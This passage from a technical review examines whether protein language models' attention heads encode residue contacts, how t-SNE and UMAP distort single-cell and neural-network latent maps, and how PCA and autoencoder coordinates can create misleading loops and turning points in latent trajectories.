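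Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the stronger claim that these models compute contacts as a Potts model does, from which positions change together. They renamed the amino acids consistently, for example by writing every K as W and every W as D. Positions that changed together still change together after the renaming, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment finds the same contacts.

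When all 20 amino-acid letters changed at random, the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its own predicted contacts on average across nine proteins. When letters changed only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%. The supervised predictor based on attention kept 2.8% and 79.3%, respectively.

This rules out the idea that the model uses abstract correlations and ignores the letters. But it is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' account, because a model that has stored facts about particular motifs can't use them once the letters have changed. The Potts model also had the advantage of being refitted after the renaming, while ESM-2 had trained only on real proteins. MSA Transformer is a fairer comparison because it takes the renamed alignment as input, and it kept just 14.7% of its contacts. So the attention maps reflect evolution, but they may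 be unreliable for a sequence unlike those in nature.

### Ten heads against thousands of perturbations

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared attention directly with the Categorical Jacobian. The attention method is simpler than the regression by Rao and colleagues.

1. Take ten proteins with known structures and run each through the model once.
2. Make every head's map symmetric, correct it for background and calculate its long-range contact precision.
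3. Rank the heads by their average precision on the ten proteins and keep the best ten.
4. For a new protein, run the model once and average the corrected maps of those ten heads.

The pairs with the highest averages are the predicted contacts. The Jacobian needs no labelled proteins, but for a protein of 300 residues it takes about 5,700 runs of the model, since each residue has 19 possible replacements. On the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the attention method was typically about 600 times faster.

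The main test used proteins that the model was unlikely to have seen. Thorstenson started with 553 structures that postdate ESM-2's training data and removed every protein with a close relative in a current version of the database that ESM-2 had trained on. This left 56 proteins, of which 39 were long enough. Thorstenson used ten of these to choose the heads and the other 29 for the test. The table gives the results for ESM-2-650M, which has 660 heads.

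| Method | Long-range precision |
|---|---|
| Average of all heads | 0.163 |
| Average of all heads in the last 30% of layers | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.369 |
| Best single head | 0.396 |
| Regression on all heads, fitted on 50 proteins | 0.457 |
| Average of the ten selected heads | 0.459 |

The ten heads beat the Jacobian by 9 percentage points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also beat it in three other models, by 5.9 to 9.4 points, but those tests used the same 29 proteins, so they are not fully independent.

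Which heads were used mattered much more than how they were combined. The plain average did as well as the regression, whereas Rao and colleagues had found the regression slightly better. The top ten heads were nearly the same with only three labelled proteins as with 50.

### The fall from earlier benchmarks

Both methods did far worse on the new proteins than on a sample of 200 from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. The score for the ten heads fell from 0.762 to 0.459, and the score for the Jacobian fell from 0.733 to 0.369. Thorstenson treats these drops as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data had raised earlier scores, because the new proteins may also be harder.

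Two differences between the benchmarks support that caution. Every protein in the older one had more than 1,000 related sequences, while the new one excludes proteins with close relatives in the database. The model may therefore have had less evolutionary evidence about the new proteins, which is different from having memorised the older ones. The benchmarks also define contacts using different carbon atoms, and the definition for the new proteins usually counts fewer pairs. The comparison between attention and the Jacobian avoids these problems because it uses the same proteins and the same definition of a contact for both methods.

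The attention method failed on ProGen2-xlarge and ProGen2-large, two models that process sequences from left to right. On the older benchmark, ProGen2-xlarge scored 0.112 with the average of ten heads and 0.193 with its best single head, compared with 0.678 for the best head in ESM-2-650M. The smaller ProGen2-large scored lower still on a set of 50 proteins, with 0.023 for the average and 0.033 for the best head. A version of the Jacobian also failed on both models.

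This may be because each position in these models can use only the residues before it, although a head could still link the later residue in a contact to the earlier one. The two models also belong to the same family and differ from ESM-2 in training data and design, so reading direction may not be the cause. Either way, the result for ESM-2 does not automatically apply to every protein transformer.

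### Why this case works

The claim about contact heads could easily have been proved wrong. The structures come from laboratory measurements independent of the model, and a fixed score replaces judgements about whether a map looks right. Heads chosen on one set of proteins are then tested on whether they identify contacts in others. Without the Jacobian for comparison, a precision of 0.459 might look poor, since more than half of the predicted contacts are wrong.

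The signal also comes from pairs of residues rather than individual ones. In the gene models, much of attention's apparent success came from the properties of individual genes. The background correction removes such effects, but leaving it out hardly changed the score of the ten protein heads (0.463 without it, 0.459 with it). Combining the heads with the Jacobian didn't improve on the heads alone, so Thorstenson found no sign that the slower method had information the heads lacked.

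However, the average of all 660 heads scored only 0.163, so a map picked at random would probably show little of the protein's structure. On the older benchmark, even the highest-ranked head in ESM-2-650M was the best one for only 45% of proteins. The clearest map for one protein may therefore come from a head that works less well on another. Finding the reliable heads takes at least a few labelled structures.

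### Does the model use its contact heads?

An attention map can contain contacts without the model relying on them to predict hidden residues. The Jacobian, which measures how changing one residue affects predictions at other positions, partly tests whether the model relies on them. The effects are strongest between residues in contact, so the model's output depends on contacts. The Jacobian and the ten heads share about three quarters of their top predicted contacts, but this doesn't show that the effects pass through those heads.

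Thorstenson ran one ablation, replacing the model's internal vectors at a chosen layer with an average vector and then recalculating the Jacobian. Precision fell from 0.733 to 0.680 at layer 32 and to 0.605 at layer 16. Thorstenson infers that the network builds up information about contacts over many layers.

These numbers are hard to interpret. As described, the intervention replaced the vectors at every position. Later layers receive information about the protein only through these vectors, so this should have erased the sequence and reduced precision to chance. The actual intervention must have been milder, and it did not target the contact heads.

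In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, to predict protein structures using residue embeddings from a separate protein model. They report that the trained model's folding depends on a small set of attention heads that track contacts. These heads overlap with heads that match repeated tokens in the original Qwen, so the training may have adapted an existing ability.

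On this account, RumiFold relies on a few contact heads to fold proteins. But its training rewarded correct structures, which favors using contacts in a way that training only to fill in residues does not. The result therefore makes it more plausible, but does not establish, that ESM-2 also uses its contact heads.

A similar experiment on ESM-2 should be feasible, since *Retrieval and competition* (2026) disabled individual heads in the smallest version to study how it predicts a protein's first residue. Researchers could disable either the ten contact heads in ESM-2-650M or ten other heads from the same layers, and compare how much worse the model becomes at predicting hidden residues. If the model uses the contact heads, disabling them should worsen predictions most for residues with many long-range contacts.

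## Maps of cells and embeddings: what t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Protein researchers can check an attention map against measured structures, but latent-space plots are harder to check because t-SNE and UMAP change the distances between points to fit them into two dimensions. The debate over what these plots preserve has been sharpest in single-cell biology, where nearly every study now includes a map with one point per cell. Plots of neural networks' internal vectors made with the same methods have the same distortions.

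### From distances to a picture

t-SNE starts from the distances between all $n$ points. For each point $x_i$, it turns the distances to the other points into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

If $\sigma_i$ is 1 and the other three points are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts every $\sigma_i$ to match it. It then combines the two probabilities for each pair into one number, $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i} + P_{i|j})/2n$.

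The points $y_i$ on the page get probabilities from a different formula:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This one falls off more slowly with distance, which leaves room for points that would otherwise crowd together. From a starting layout, the program moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

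A pair of close neighbours drawn far apart adds a lot to this sum. A pair with $P_{ij}$ near zero adds almost nothing, and affects the layout only through the denominator of $Q$, which pushes all points apart.

UMAP's graph links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours by default. Linked points attract each other, and each point also moves away from a random sample of the rest. The main difference from t-SNE is that the attraction is stronger, which makes clusters tighter and more distinct, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers including UMAP's lead developer. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) adds that shortcuts in UMAP's code change what it optimises, and that researchers took several years to work out what it actually optimises.

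### Why sizes, gaps and positions are unreliable

The size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to how varied its members are. If the three distances in the example were ten times as large, t-SNE's $\sigma_i$ would also be ten times as large, and the probabilities would be the same. UMAP has a similar effect. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) applied UMAP to two clusters of 500 points, one with ten times the spread of the other, and the two appeared at about the same size on the map.

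The width of a gap between clusters is unreliable because two clusters with no neighbours in common have probabilities near zero whether they are moderately or extremely far apart. A gap can also appear where the data have none. For example, on maps of human genetic variation, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving tick marks off the axes so that readers aren't tempted to measure distances.

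The arrangement of clusters depends partly on the starting layout. When Sankaran and colleagues mapped 2,683 blood cells with UMAP, the standard starting layout produced a map with natural killer cells next to T cells, a related type. A random starting layout split the natural killer cells into two groups on opposite sides of other cell types, even though the groups shared many neighbours in the data.

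Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. Two points can be 1 apart on a line, and three can all be 1 apart in a plane, as an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at distance 1 from each of them must lie outside the plane, forming a tetrahedron. On a flat page, the least distorted arrangement of these four points is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. In general, $n+1$ equidistant points fit in $n$ dimensions but not in fewer.

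The problem grows with the number of points. If $n$ points in a plane are all at least 1 apart, a packing argument shows that the largest distance between them is at least $\sqrt{n} - 1$. In a map of 100 equidistant points, some pairs must therefore be at least nine times as far apart as others. Real data are often close to equidistant, because distances between points with thousands of coordinates tend to be similar.

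### The elephant and the reply

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured the distortion on several datasets, mostly from mouse neurons, embryos and stem cells. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest on the map. The Jaccard distance between the two lists (0 if they are identical, 1 if they share nothing) averaged above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

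Part of that loss occurs before t-SNE or UMAP starts, because the usual workflow first reduces the data to about 50 dimensions with PCA. But the maps also differed from the PCA data, with average Jaccard distances above 0.8.

To test how well the maps preserve larger structure, Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another. The rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the gene data. They also searched one embryo dataset for groups of three to eight equidistant cells and found more than 2.5 million. Some groups were tightly packed and others widely spread, but both looked equally scattered on the UMAP map. Across groups like these, mapping increased the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest by a factor of 4 to 200.

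They also write that preserving the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. But that number matches $8 \ln n / \epsilon^2$, a standard formula for how many dimensions are enough for any dataset, so a particular dataset may need far fewer.

Distortions like these can change a scientific conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged two pancreas datasets with each of two programs, and in the gene data both programs mixed the cells about equally well. The UMAP maps, however, showed good mixing for one program and poor mixing for the other, so a reader would have preferred the first without good reason.

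As a null comparison, they also fitted UMAP to real cells and then used it to place random, evenly spread points on the same map. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells.

These maps are also commonly used to confirm that clusters are real, which is circular. Standard software finds the clusters and draws the map from the same nearest-neighbour graph, so their looking distinct on the map is not independent evidence that they exist.

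In the best-known part of the paper, Chari and Pachter arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. They used Picasso, a neural network they built to fit cells into any outline the user chooses while preserving distances as well as it can. On three datasets, the elephant-shaped maps preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and preserved the spread within cell types better. They concluded that such maps are "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses".

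Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure distance, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added four measures, and the table gives results for all six on the same three datasets. They also tested two-dimensional PCA, which scored best on the two distance measures and about as badly as the elephant on the other four.

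| Measure | Question it answers | t-SNE and UMAP compared with the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between types | Are similar cell types closer together on the map? | Similar or worse |
| Spread within types | Do more varied types cover more of the map? | Similar or worse |
| Neighbour recall | Are a cell's 10 neighbours on the map also its neighbours in the data? | 15–40%, against under 5% |
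| Neighbour accuracy | Are its neighbours on the map of the same type? | Over 90%, against under 62% |
| Silhouette score | Do types form compact, separate islands? | Higher by more than 0.3 |
| Adjusted mutual information | Would clustering the map recover the types? | Higher by more than 0.25 |

The two sides' figures for neighbours are compatible, since a recall of 40% equals a Jaccard distance of 0.75. The recall is low, but random placement on a map of 10,000 cells would give only about 0.1%. Most of a cell's neighbours on the map are therefore cells of the right type, though not its true nearest neighbours.

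A biologist can use the map to make a good first guess at an unlabelled cell's type, but not to tell whether type A resembles type B more than type C, because an elephant-shaped map is about as good for that. The elephant result shows that the two distance scores can't distinguish a useful map from an arbitrary one, not that t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary.

Lause and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could favour methods that draw clusters, because the cell types came from clustering the same data. They therefore simulated cells with known classes, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes. But these classes were distinct by design, so the simulation doesn't test how the methods handle gradual transitions between cell types. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, where the main pattern is gradual change over time. UMAP and especially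 t-SNE drew separate clusters, while the method PHATE showed the continuous development.

Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its label less well than its neighbours in higher dimensions did, while Lause and colleagues found that the map did as well as the gene data or better. The two studies used different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10) and some different datasets, which may explain the disagreement.

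Both sides agree that researchers should not calculate results from the two map coordinates, and that they should test any pattern they see on a map in the full data. They disagree about whether maps are a good place to look for patterns. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, think they are, and give examples in which maps exposed duplicated samples, wrong labels and differences between laboratory batches.

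### The same picture from almost unclustered data

Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the gene data. They took this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide to cell types. But it also means that clusters look more separate on the map than they are in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can exaggerate this separation without limit.

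The silhouette score of a point is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean strong separation and scores near 0 mean hardly any. According to the theorem, for any clustered dataset there is another whose average silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. At every perplexity, t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for both datasets.

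The proof depends on a cancellation. Add a constant $C$ to every squared distance, and the numerator of $P_{j|i}$ becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Every term in the denominator gains the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, just as with the softmax in attention.

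Two clusters whose points are all 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters have a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances raises them from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009. The distances become 31.64 and 31.76, and the score falls to 0.004. The points are now almost equidistant, but a t-SNE plot can still show the same two separate clusters.

Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and the two t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable. UMAP also drew much the same clusters for both, though in different positions. Reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact cancellation, but in their tests on simulated clusters, datasets with very different separation still gave similar maps.

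The impostor keeps every point's neighbours in the same order of distance and changes only how much nearer one is than another. One way to build it is to give each point an extra coordinate of its own, which is much like adding independent noise to thousands of gene measurements. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring such noise can be useful. The theorem therefore fits the findings of Lause and colleagues, because t-SNE can correctly show which cells are closest to each other without showing how distinct the groups are.

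Maps of nearly equidistant data are also unstable. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and got t-SNE to draw very different patterns through carefully chosen changes of no more than about 1% in the squared distances. They prove that datasets this close to equidistant can produce every map t-SNE can produce for that number of points.

A single added point can ruin a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the clusters clearly. When they added a point at the average position of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the map, while a PCA plot hardly changed.

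The data has so many dimensions that the points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their average. The new point, placed at that average, therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of them and took a large share of the probability that t-SNE assigns to their neighbours. Adding a single point changed UMAP's plot less, though adding several could still change its clusters considerably.

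t-SNE can hide genuine outliers because it can't place a point more than a few map-widths from the rest, however far away it is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

These results show what can happen, and some of them use data constructed to make the methods fail. Earlier theorems prove that data with well-separated, rounded clusters will give a clustered map, but a clustered map doesn't prove that the data has such clusters.

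### Plots of a network's own latent space

Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that use t-SNE or UMAP to plot what a neural network has learned. The usual reasoning is that if the network has learned to tell the classes apart, its vectors for each class should form a separate cluster.

To test this, they trained the image classifier VGG11 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a low learning rate so that it improved slowly. They plotted the output of its last convolutional layer at four moments in training, using both UMAP and t-SNE. The network was about 70% accurate at one of these moments and more than 90% accurate at the other three. They showed the four pairs of plots to colleagues in their department and asked which pair came from the least accurate network. About half chose correctly.

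The test was informal and is described in one paragraph of an appendix. Draganov and Dohn used one network and one dataset, and they don't report how many people took part. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the plots may have helped a little. But if ten people took part, there would be about an 8% chance of five or more being right by luck.

The design also allows another explanation. VGG11 has three more layers after the one plotted, so the features may already have been good when accuracy was 70%, with the later layers still learning to use them. In that case the plots showed the features correctly, but readers should not have expected them to show accuracy.

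MNIST is also an easy case, because t-SNE and UMAP group the digits fairly well from the raw pixels alone. A plot of the untrained network's vectors, or of the pixels, would show how much of the grouping comes from training. A probe trained on the full vectors and tested on new images shows directly whether the vectors separate the classes.

Draganov and Dohn give two more examples of UMAP plots that don't reflect the shape of the data. UMAP produced much the same plot for a flat sheet of points, a sheet with a line of points sticking out of it, and a sheet with extreme noise in the third dimension. When they added 10 or 20 points to the surface of a rolled-up sheet, which didn't change its shape, the plot changed considerably. PCA showed the differences between the first three datasets, and its plot of the rolled-up sheet stayed the same when the points were added.

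A latent plot can also make a network look more certain than it is. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) gave photographs of textures to a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, none of which was a texture. In the full latent space, the vectors for some of the textures resembled both the objects and the other textures. The t-SNE plot placed these textures inside neat clusters of deer, trucks and cars, so a reader would conclude that the network had mistaken them for those objects.

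### Checking a map point by point

Liu and colleagues trace such errors to sudden jumps in where t-SNE places points. To find these jumps, they freeze a finished map, add one new point to the data and calculate where it would go on the map. In one test, they moved the new point steadily from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another that overlapped it. Between 47% and 48% of the way across, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. The map therefore hides the overlap by placing points from it clearly in one cluster or the other.

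They turned this into two scores for each point.

- The perturbation score is how far a point moves on the map after a moderate change to its data. High scores mark places where the map may have separated a continuous group.
- The singularity score measures how sensitive a point's place is to a tiny change. High scores scattered all over a map suggest that its small clusters are artefacts, usually because the perplexity is too low.

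Without using labels, the perturbation score identified the misplaced textures with an average AUROC of 0.75 in three clusters. It is moderately useful as a warning, but it would miss many misplaced points.

The distortions software package, by Sankaran and colleagues, borrows an idea from cartography. Mapmakers draw small circles on a globe and show how a flat map stretches them. The package draws an ellipse at each point of a t-SNE or UMAP map to show how much the method stretched or squeezed the data there, and in which direction. In the example with two clusters of unequal spread, the ellipses were smaller in the cluster that UMAP had shrunk, revealing the difference in spread that was missing from the map.

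The package also flags broken neighbourhoods, where points close together in the data are far apart on the map. Sankaran and colleagues tried this on a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton, whose true shape is easy to see. UMAP had flattened the skeleton and pulled its left and right shoulders apart, and the package flagged the shoulders. On the blood-cell map it flagged 72 cells, including natural killer cells whose neighbours were spread across three cell types. The number of flagged points depends on thresholds the user sets.

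Other recent work compares whole maps, often using two scores: trustworthiness, which is high if neighbours on the map are neighbours in the data, and continuity, which is high if neighbours in the data stay together on the map. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports that t-SNE generally scores higher than UMAP on both, but that small changes to the data affect both methods. In one comparison, the two methods had similar average trustworthiness over repeated random samples, but distances on the UMAP maps varied much more from sample to sample. A good average score therefore does not guarantee that the layout would look the same with slightly different data.

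Different diagnostics can lead to different perplexities for the same data. On one set of mouse brain cells, Liu and colleagues' singularity score led to a perplexity of 95, while an older method, scDEED, gave either 10 or 145, depending on which of its two rules they used. *MEDAL* (2026), which introduces another point-by-point check, found a similar conflict on MNIST. Its own method gave a larger perplexity than the singularity score and another method, EMBEDR, which both gave the smallest one available.

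Sankaran and colleagues' maps of 2,000 cells from the hydra, a small freshwater animal, suggest one reason for such conflicts. With a perplexity of 80, t-SNE placed rare cell types correctly but exaggerated the gaps between common ones. With a perplexity of 500, it showed the gradual transitions between common types but placed some neighbouring cells at opposite edges of the map. The better perplexity depends on whether the biologist is studying the rare types or the transitions, and a paper about both would need both maps.

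## Latent trajectories: loops from smooth data and coordinates that are not unique

A map of cells shows each cell at one moment. When a dataset follows a single system through time, researchers can join the points in time order and draw a latent trajectory. Its loops, turning points and slow stretches may not reflect the system's behavior, because PCA can produce loops and turning points from noise, and speed in a network's latent space depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

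### Where researchers plot trajectories

Many of these plots come from neuroscience. The firing rates of $N$ neurons at one moment define a point in $N$-dimensional space, and this point traces a path as an animal performs a task. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, analysed recordings from monkeys and rats in this way. Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Trajectories*, apply the same idea to EEG and MEG, which measure human brain activity from outside the head. They write that five to seven principal components often capture 80% to 90% of the variance, even in very high-dimensional data.

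Researchers who simulate fluids can also treat the velocities at every grid point as one long vector and plot its path. To make such simulations faster, they may use an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses the full state into a few latent numbers and whose decoder turns these back into the full state. A second network learns how the latent numbers change over time. The reduced model then encodes a starting state, follows the latent numbers forward with little computation and decodes the result. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, give the example of a filmed pendulum. Each frame may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, but the pendulum's angle and speed describe its state completely.

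### A parabola from a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path with no structure at all. Suppose a point takes $n$ steps, each a random vector with an average of zero, in a space with many more dimensions than steps. For a long walk, after centring, component $k$ at step $t$ and its share of the variance are

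$$\text{PC}_k(t) = \frac{A}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

where $A$ sets the overall scale. The first component has 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%.

A random walk gives such a regular result because its steps in a very high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the path is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the path's shape, so every such walk has nearly the same PCA plot.

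The cosines come from the table of inner products between positions. If each step has length 1, the inner product of the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. Apart from its ends, the inverse of this table replaces each value $f(t)$ in a sequence by $2f(t) - f(t-1) - f(t+1)$. A cosine goes through this operation with its shape unchanged:

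$$2\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n} - \cos\frac{\pi k (t-1)}{n} - \cos\frac{\pi k (t+1)}{n} = 2\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}$$

For a long walk, the factor multiplying the cosine is about $(\pi k/n)^2$. The original table reverses this operation, so it multiplies the same cosine by about $(n/\pi k)^2$, and the variances fall as $1/k^2$.

Plotting the first two components against each other gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The path moves from one side to the other and turns exactly halfway through the walk, so a reader could easily mistake it for a system that changed direction there.

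Plotted against each other, the second and third components form a loop. The path crosses itself at a point it reaches one sixth and five sixths of the way through, as if the system had returned to an earlier state. But in a walk of 1,000 steps of length 1, the positions at those two moments are about 26 apart in the full space, compared with about 32 for the start and end of the whole walk.

A high share of variance in a few components doesn't rule out a random walk either. By the formula, a random walk has 89% of its variance in the first five components and 92% in the first seven, slightly more than is usual for EEG and MEG.

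The formula matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions almost perfectly. The distribution of the steps makes little difference as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps. A strong pull towards a central point does matter. The plots hardly changed when each step of a simulated walk also removed 0.01% of the distance to the centre, but the curves were unrecognisable when it removed 10%.

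Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how to read plots of neural network training, in which the path follows the network's parameters after each update. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and applied PCA to 1,500 updates from the middle of training. The plots showed a parabola and looked almost the same as those of a random walk, so the parabola itself gave no information about training. The main difference was extra variance in the first component, which turned the ends of the parabola slightly outwards. A random walk with a steady drift would have this extra variance, so they concluded that training was moving in a consistent direction.

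### Loops from smoothness and delays

Recordings of real systems are rarely random walks, but many are smooth, and smoothness alone can produce waves. Shinn showed this in a 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations", which Dyer and Kording discuss in their commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023). If a signal changes slowly, neighbouring moments are similar, so slow waves can account for most of its variance even if nothing in the system oscillates. Small shifts in time between otherwise similar signals have a comparable effect. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of a network trained on nuclear data, describes the usual signature, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance.

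A blog post by Konstantin (2012) shows in a few lines of code how PCA can produce a circle from a random signal. The code repeats each of 50 random numbers five times to make a signal, then creates 1,000 copies, each starting at a random place and wrapping round from the end to the beginning. PCA on these copies returns sine and cosine waves because the random shifts make the covariance between two moments depend only on the gap between them. Any covariance matrix with this property has such waves as its principal components. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency also have equal variance, so they form a circle when plotted against each other.

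The same thing happens in space. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that if a physical system on a lattice has the same statistics at every site, its principal components correspond to waves set by the lattice. The wave shapes follow from this symmetry, but a researcher can still learn something about the system from the variances, which are related to the strength of each wave in the sampled data.

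Delays between neurons can produce a loop in another way. Suppose every neuron follows the same signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its activity is

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

Without the shifts, the population's activity moves out and back along one line. The shifts add a second direction, in which the activity follows the signal's rate of change, $z'(t)$. If the signal rises and falls once, $z'(t)$ is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so the path goes out on one side, comes back on the other and closes into a loop.

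Kobak and colleagues found this effect in recordings of 832 neurons from two monkeys that had to decide which of two vibrations on a fingertip was faster. The decision-related components resembled derivatives of one another, and the researchers thought slight timing differences between neurons were the likely cause. A later paper on the method, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, gives the calculation above. It notes that such differences are unavoidable when experimenters pool neurons recorded in separate sessions, because an animal doesn't respond at exactly the same time in every session.

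More specialised methods don't necessarily solve the problem. jPCA is designed to find rotations in neural activity, but Dyer and Kording cite a study in which it found rotations that did not exist.

### When a loop or turning point is real

Some systems do move in loops. *Data-Driven Nonlinear State Observation using Video Measurements* (2023) applied PCA to video of an oscillating system and compared the path with the Oregonator, a standard model of oscillating chemical reactions. The first three components traced a closed cycle with the bow-tie shape that the model predicts. The model also has one abrupt change in each period, and the plotted path had long stretches with few points where the system moved quickly.

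This is better evidence than a single loop because the model predicted details that smoothness alone would not produce, and the system went through the same steep stage in every period. The random walk traced its loop only once. The path from the video was noisier than the model's, but the noise affects only the fine detail.

Turning points can be informative too. The second component of a random walk turns halfway through only because all the steps have the same typical size. If a system changes quickly at first and slowly later, the turn comes earlier, roughly halfway along the total length of the path. For example, if the steps in the first quarter of a walk are three times as long as the rest, the fast and slow stages cover equal lengths, and the second component turns where the fast stage ends, a quarter of the way through. The first component roughly tracks how far the system has developed,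 and the turn marks the middle of that development. The turn need not mark a boundary between stages. It does so in this example only because the two stages were chosen to have equal lengths.

A turning point in a latent trajectory needs support from a different measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots how the function a transformer computes changes during training, and warns that such curves can have turning points for purely mathematical reasons. The paper treats the trend in its plots as meaningful only because the model's errors on data unlike the training data followed the same trend.

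### The same predictions from different latent spaces

PCA axes are unique apart from their signs, as long as no two components have equal variance. Comparing conditions still requires fitting one set of axes to the data from all conditions, as Hadid and colleagues point out, because separate fits give different axes. An autoencoder's latent coordinates are much less constrained than PCA axes.

Call the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$. Take any smooth, invertible change of coordinates $h$, and define a new pair

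$$E'(x) = h(E(x)), \qquad D'(w) = D(h^{-1}(w))$$

The decoder undoes the change, so $D'(E'(x)) = D(E(x))$ and every restored state is the same as before. If the old latent vector moves according to $\dot z = g(z)$, the new one, $w = h(z)$, moves according to

$$\dot w = J_h(z)\,g(z), \qquad z = h^{-1}(w)$$

where $J_h$ is the table of rates of change of $h$. With this new rule of motion, all predictions of the future are the same too. This is like the freedom in queries and keys, except that $h$ can bend the space as well as stretch it. A network of fixed size may not be able to represent every $h$ exactly, but it can usually absorb a linear one into the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder.

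Take a latent vector that moves around a circle at constant speed:

$$\dot z_1 = -z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1$$

Now stretch the first axis by a factor of three, so that $w_1 = 3z_1$ and $w_2 = z_2$. The motion becomes

$$\dot w_1 = -3w_2, \qquad \dot w_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}w_1$$

and the circle becomes an ellipse. The table compares an orbit of radius 1 with its stretched version.

| Property | Circle | Ellipse |
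|---|---|---|
| Speed | Always 1 | Between 1 and 3 |
| Curvature | Always 1 | Between 0.11 and 3 |
| Distance between opposite points | Always 2 | Between 2 and 6 |
| Time for one lap | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| Fixed points | One, at the centre | One, at the centre |
| Nearby orbits | Closed | Closed |

On the ellipse, the system seems to slow down and turn sharply at the two ends. A neuroscientist might interpret the ends as special brain states, and an engineer might look for two critical phases of a flow. On the circle, no state is special. Since both models make the same predictions, the data can't show which plot is right.

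A smooth invertible change of latent coordinates can alter distances, speeds and curvatures. It preserves the number of fixed points and closed orbits, whether each is stable, how long each closed orbit takes, and the order in which the system passes through its states. Claims about a latent trajectory are therefore safer if they concern the preserved properties. A researcher who needs a speed can decode the trajectory and measure how fast the decoded state changes in physical units, which gives the same result for the circle and the ellipse.

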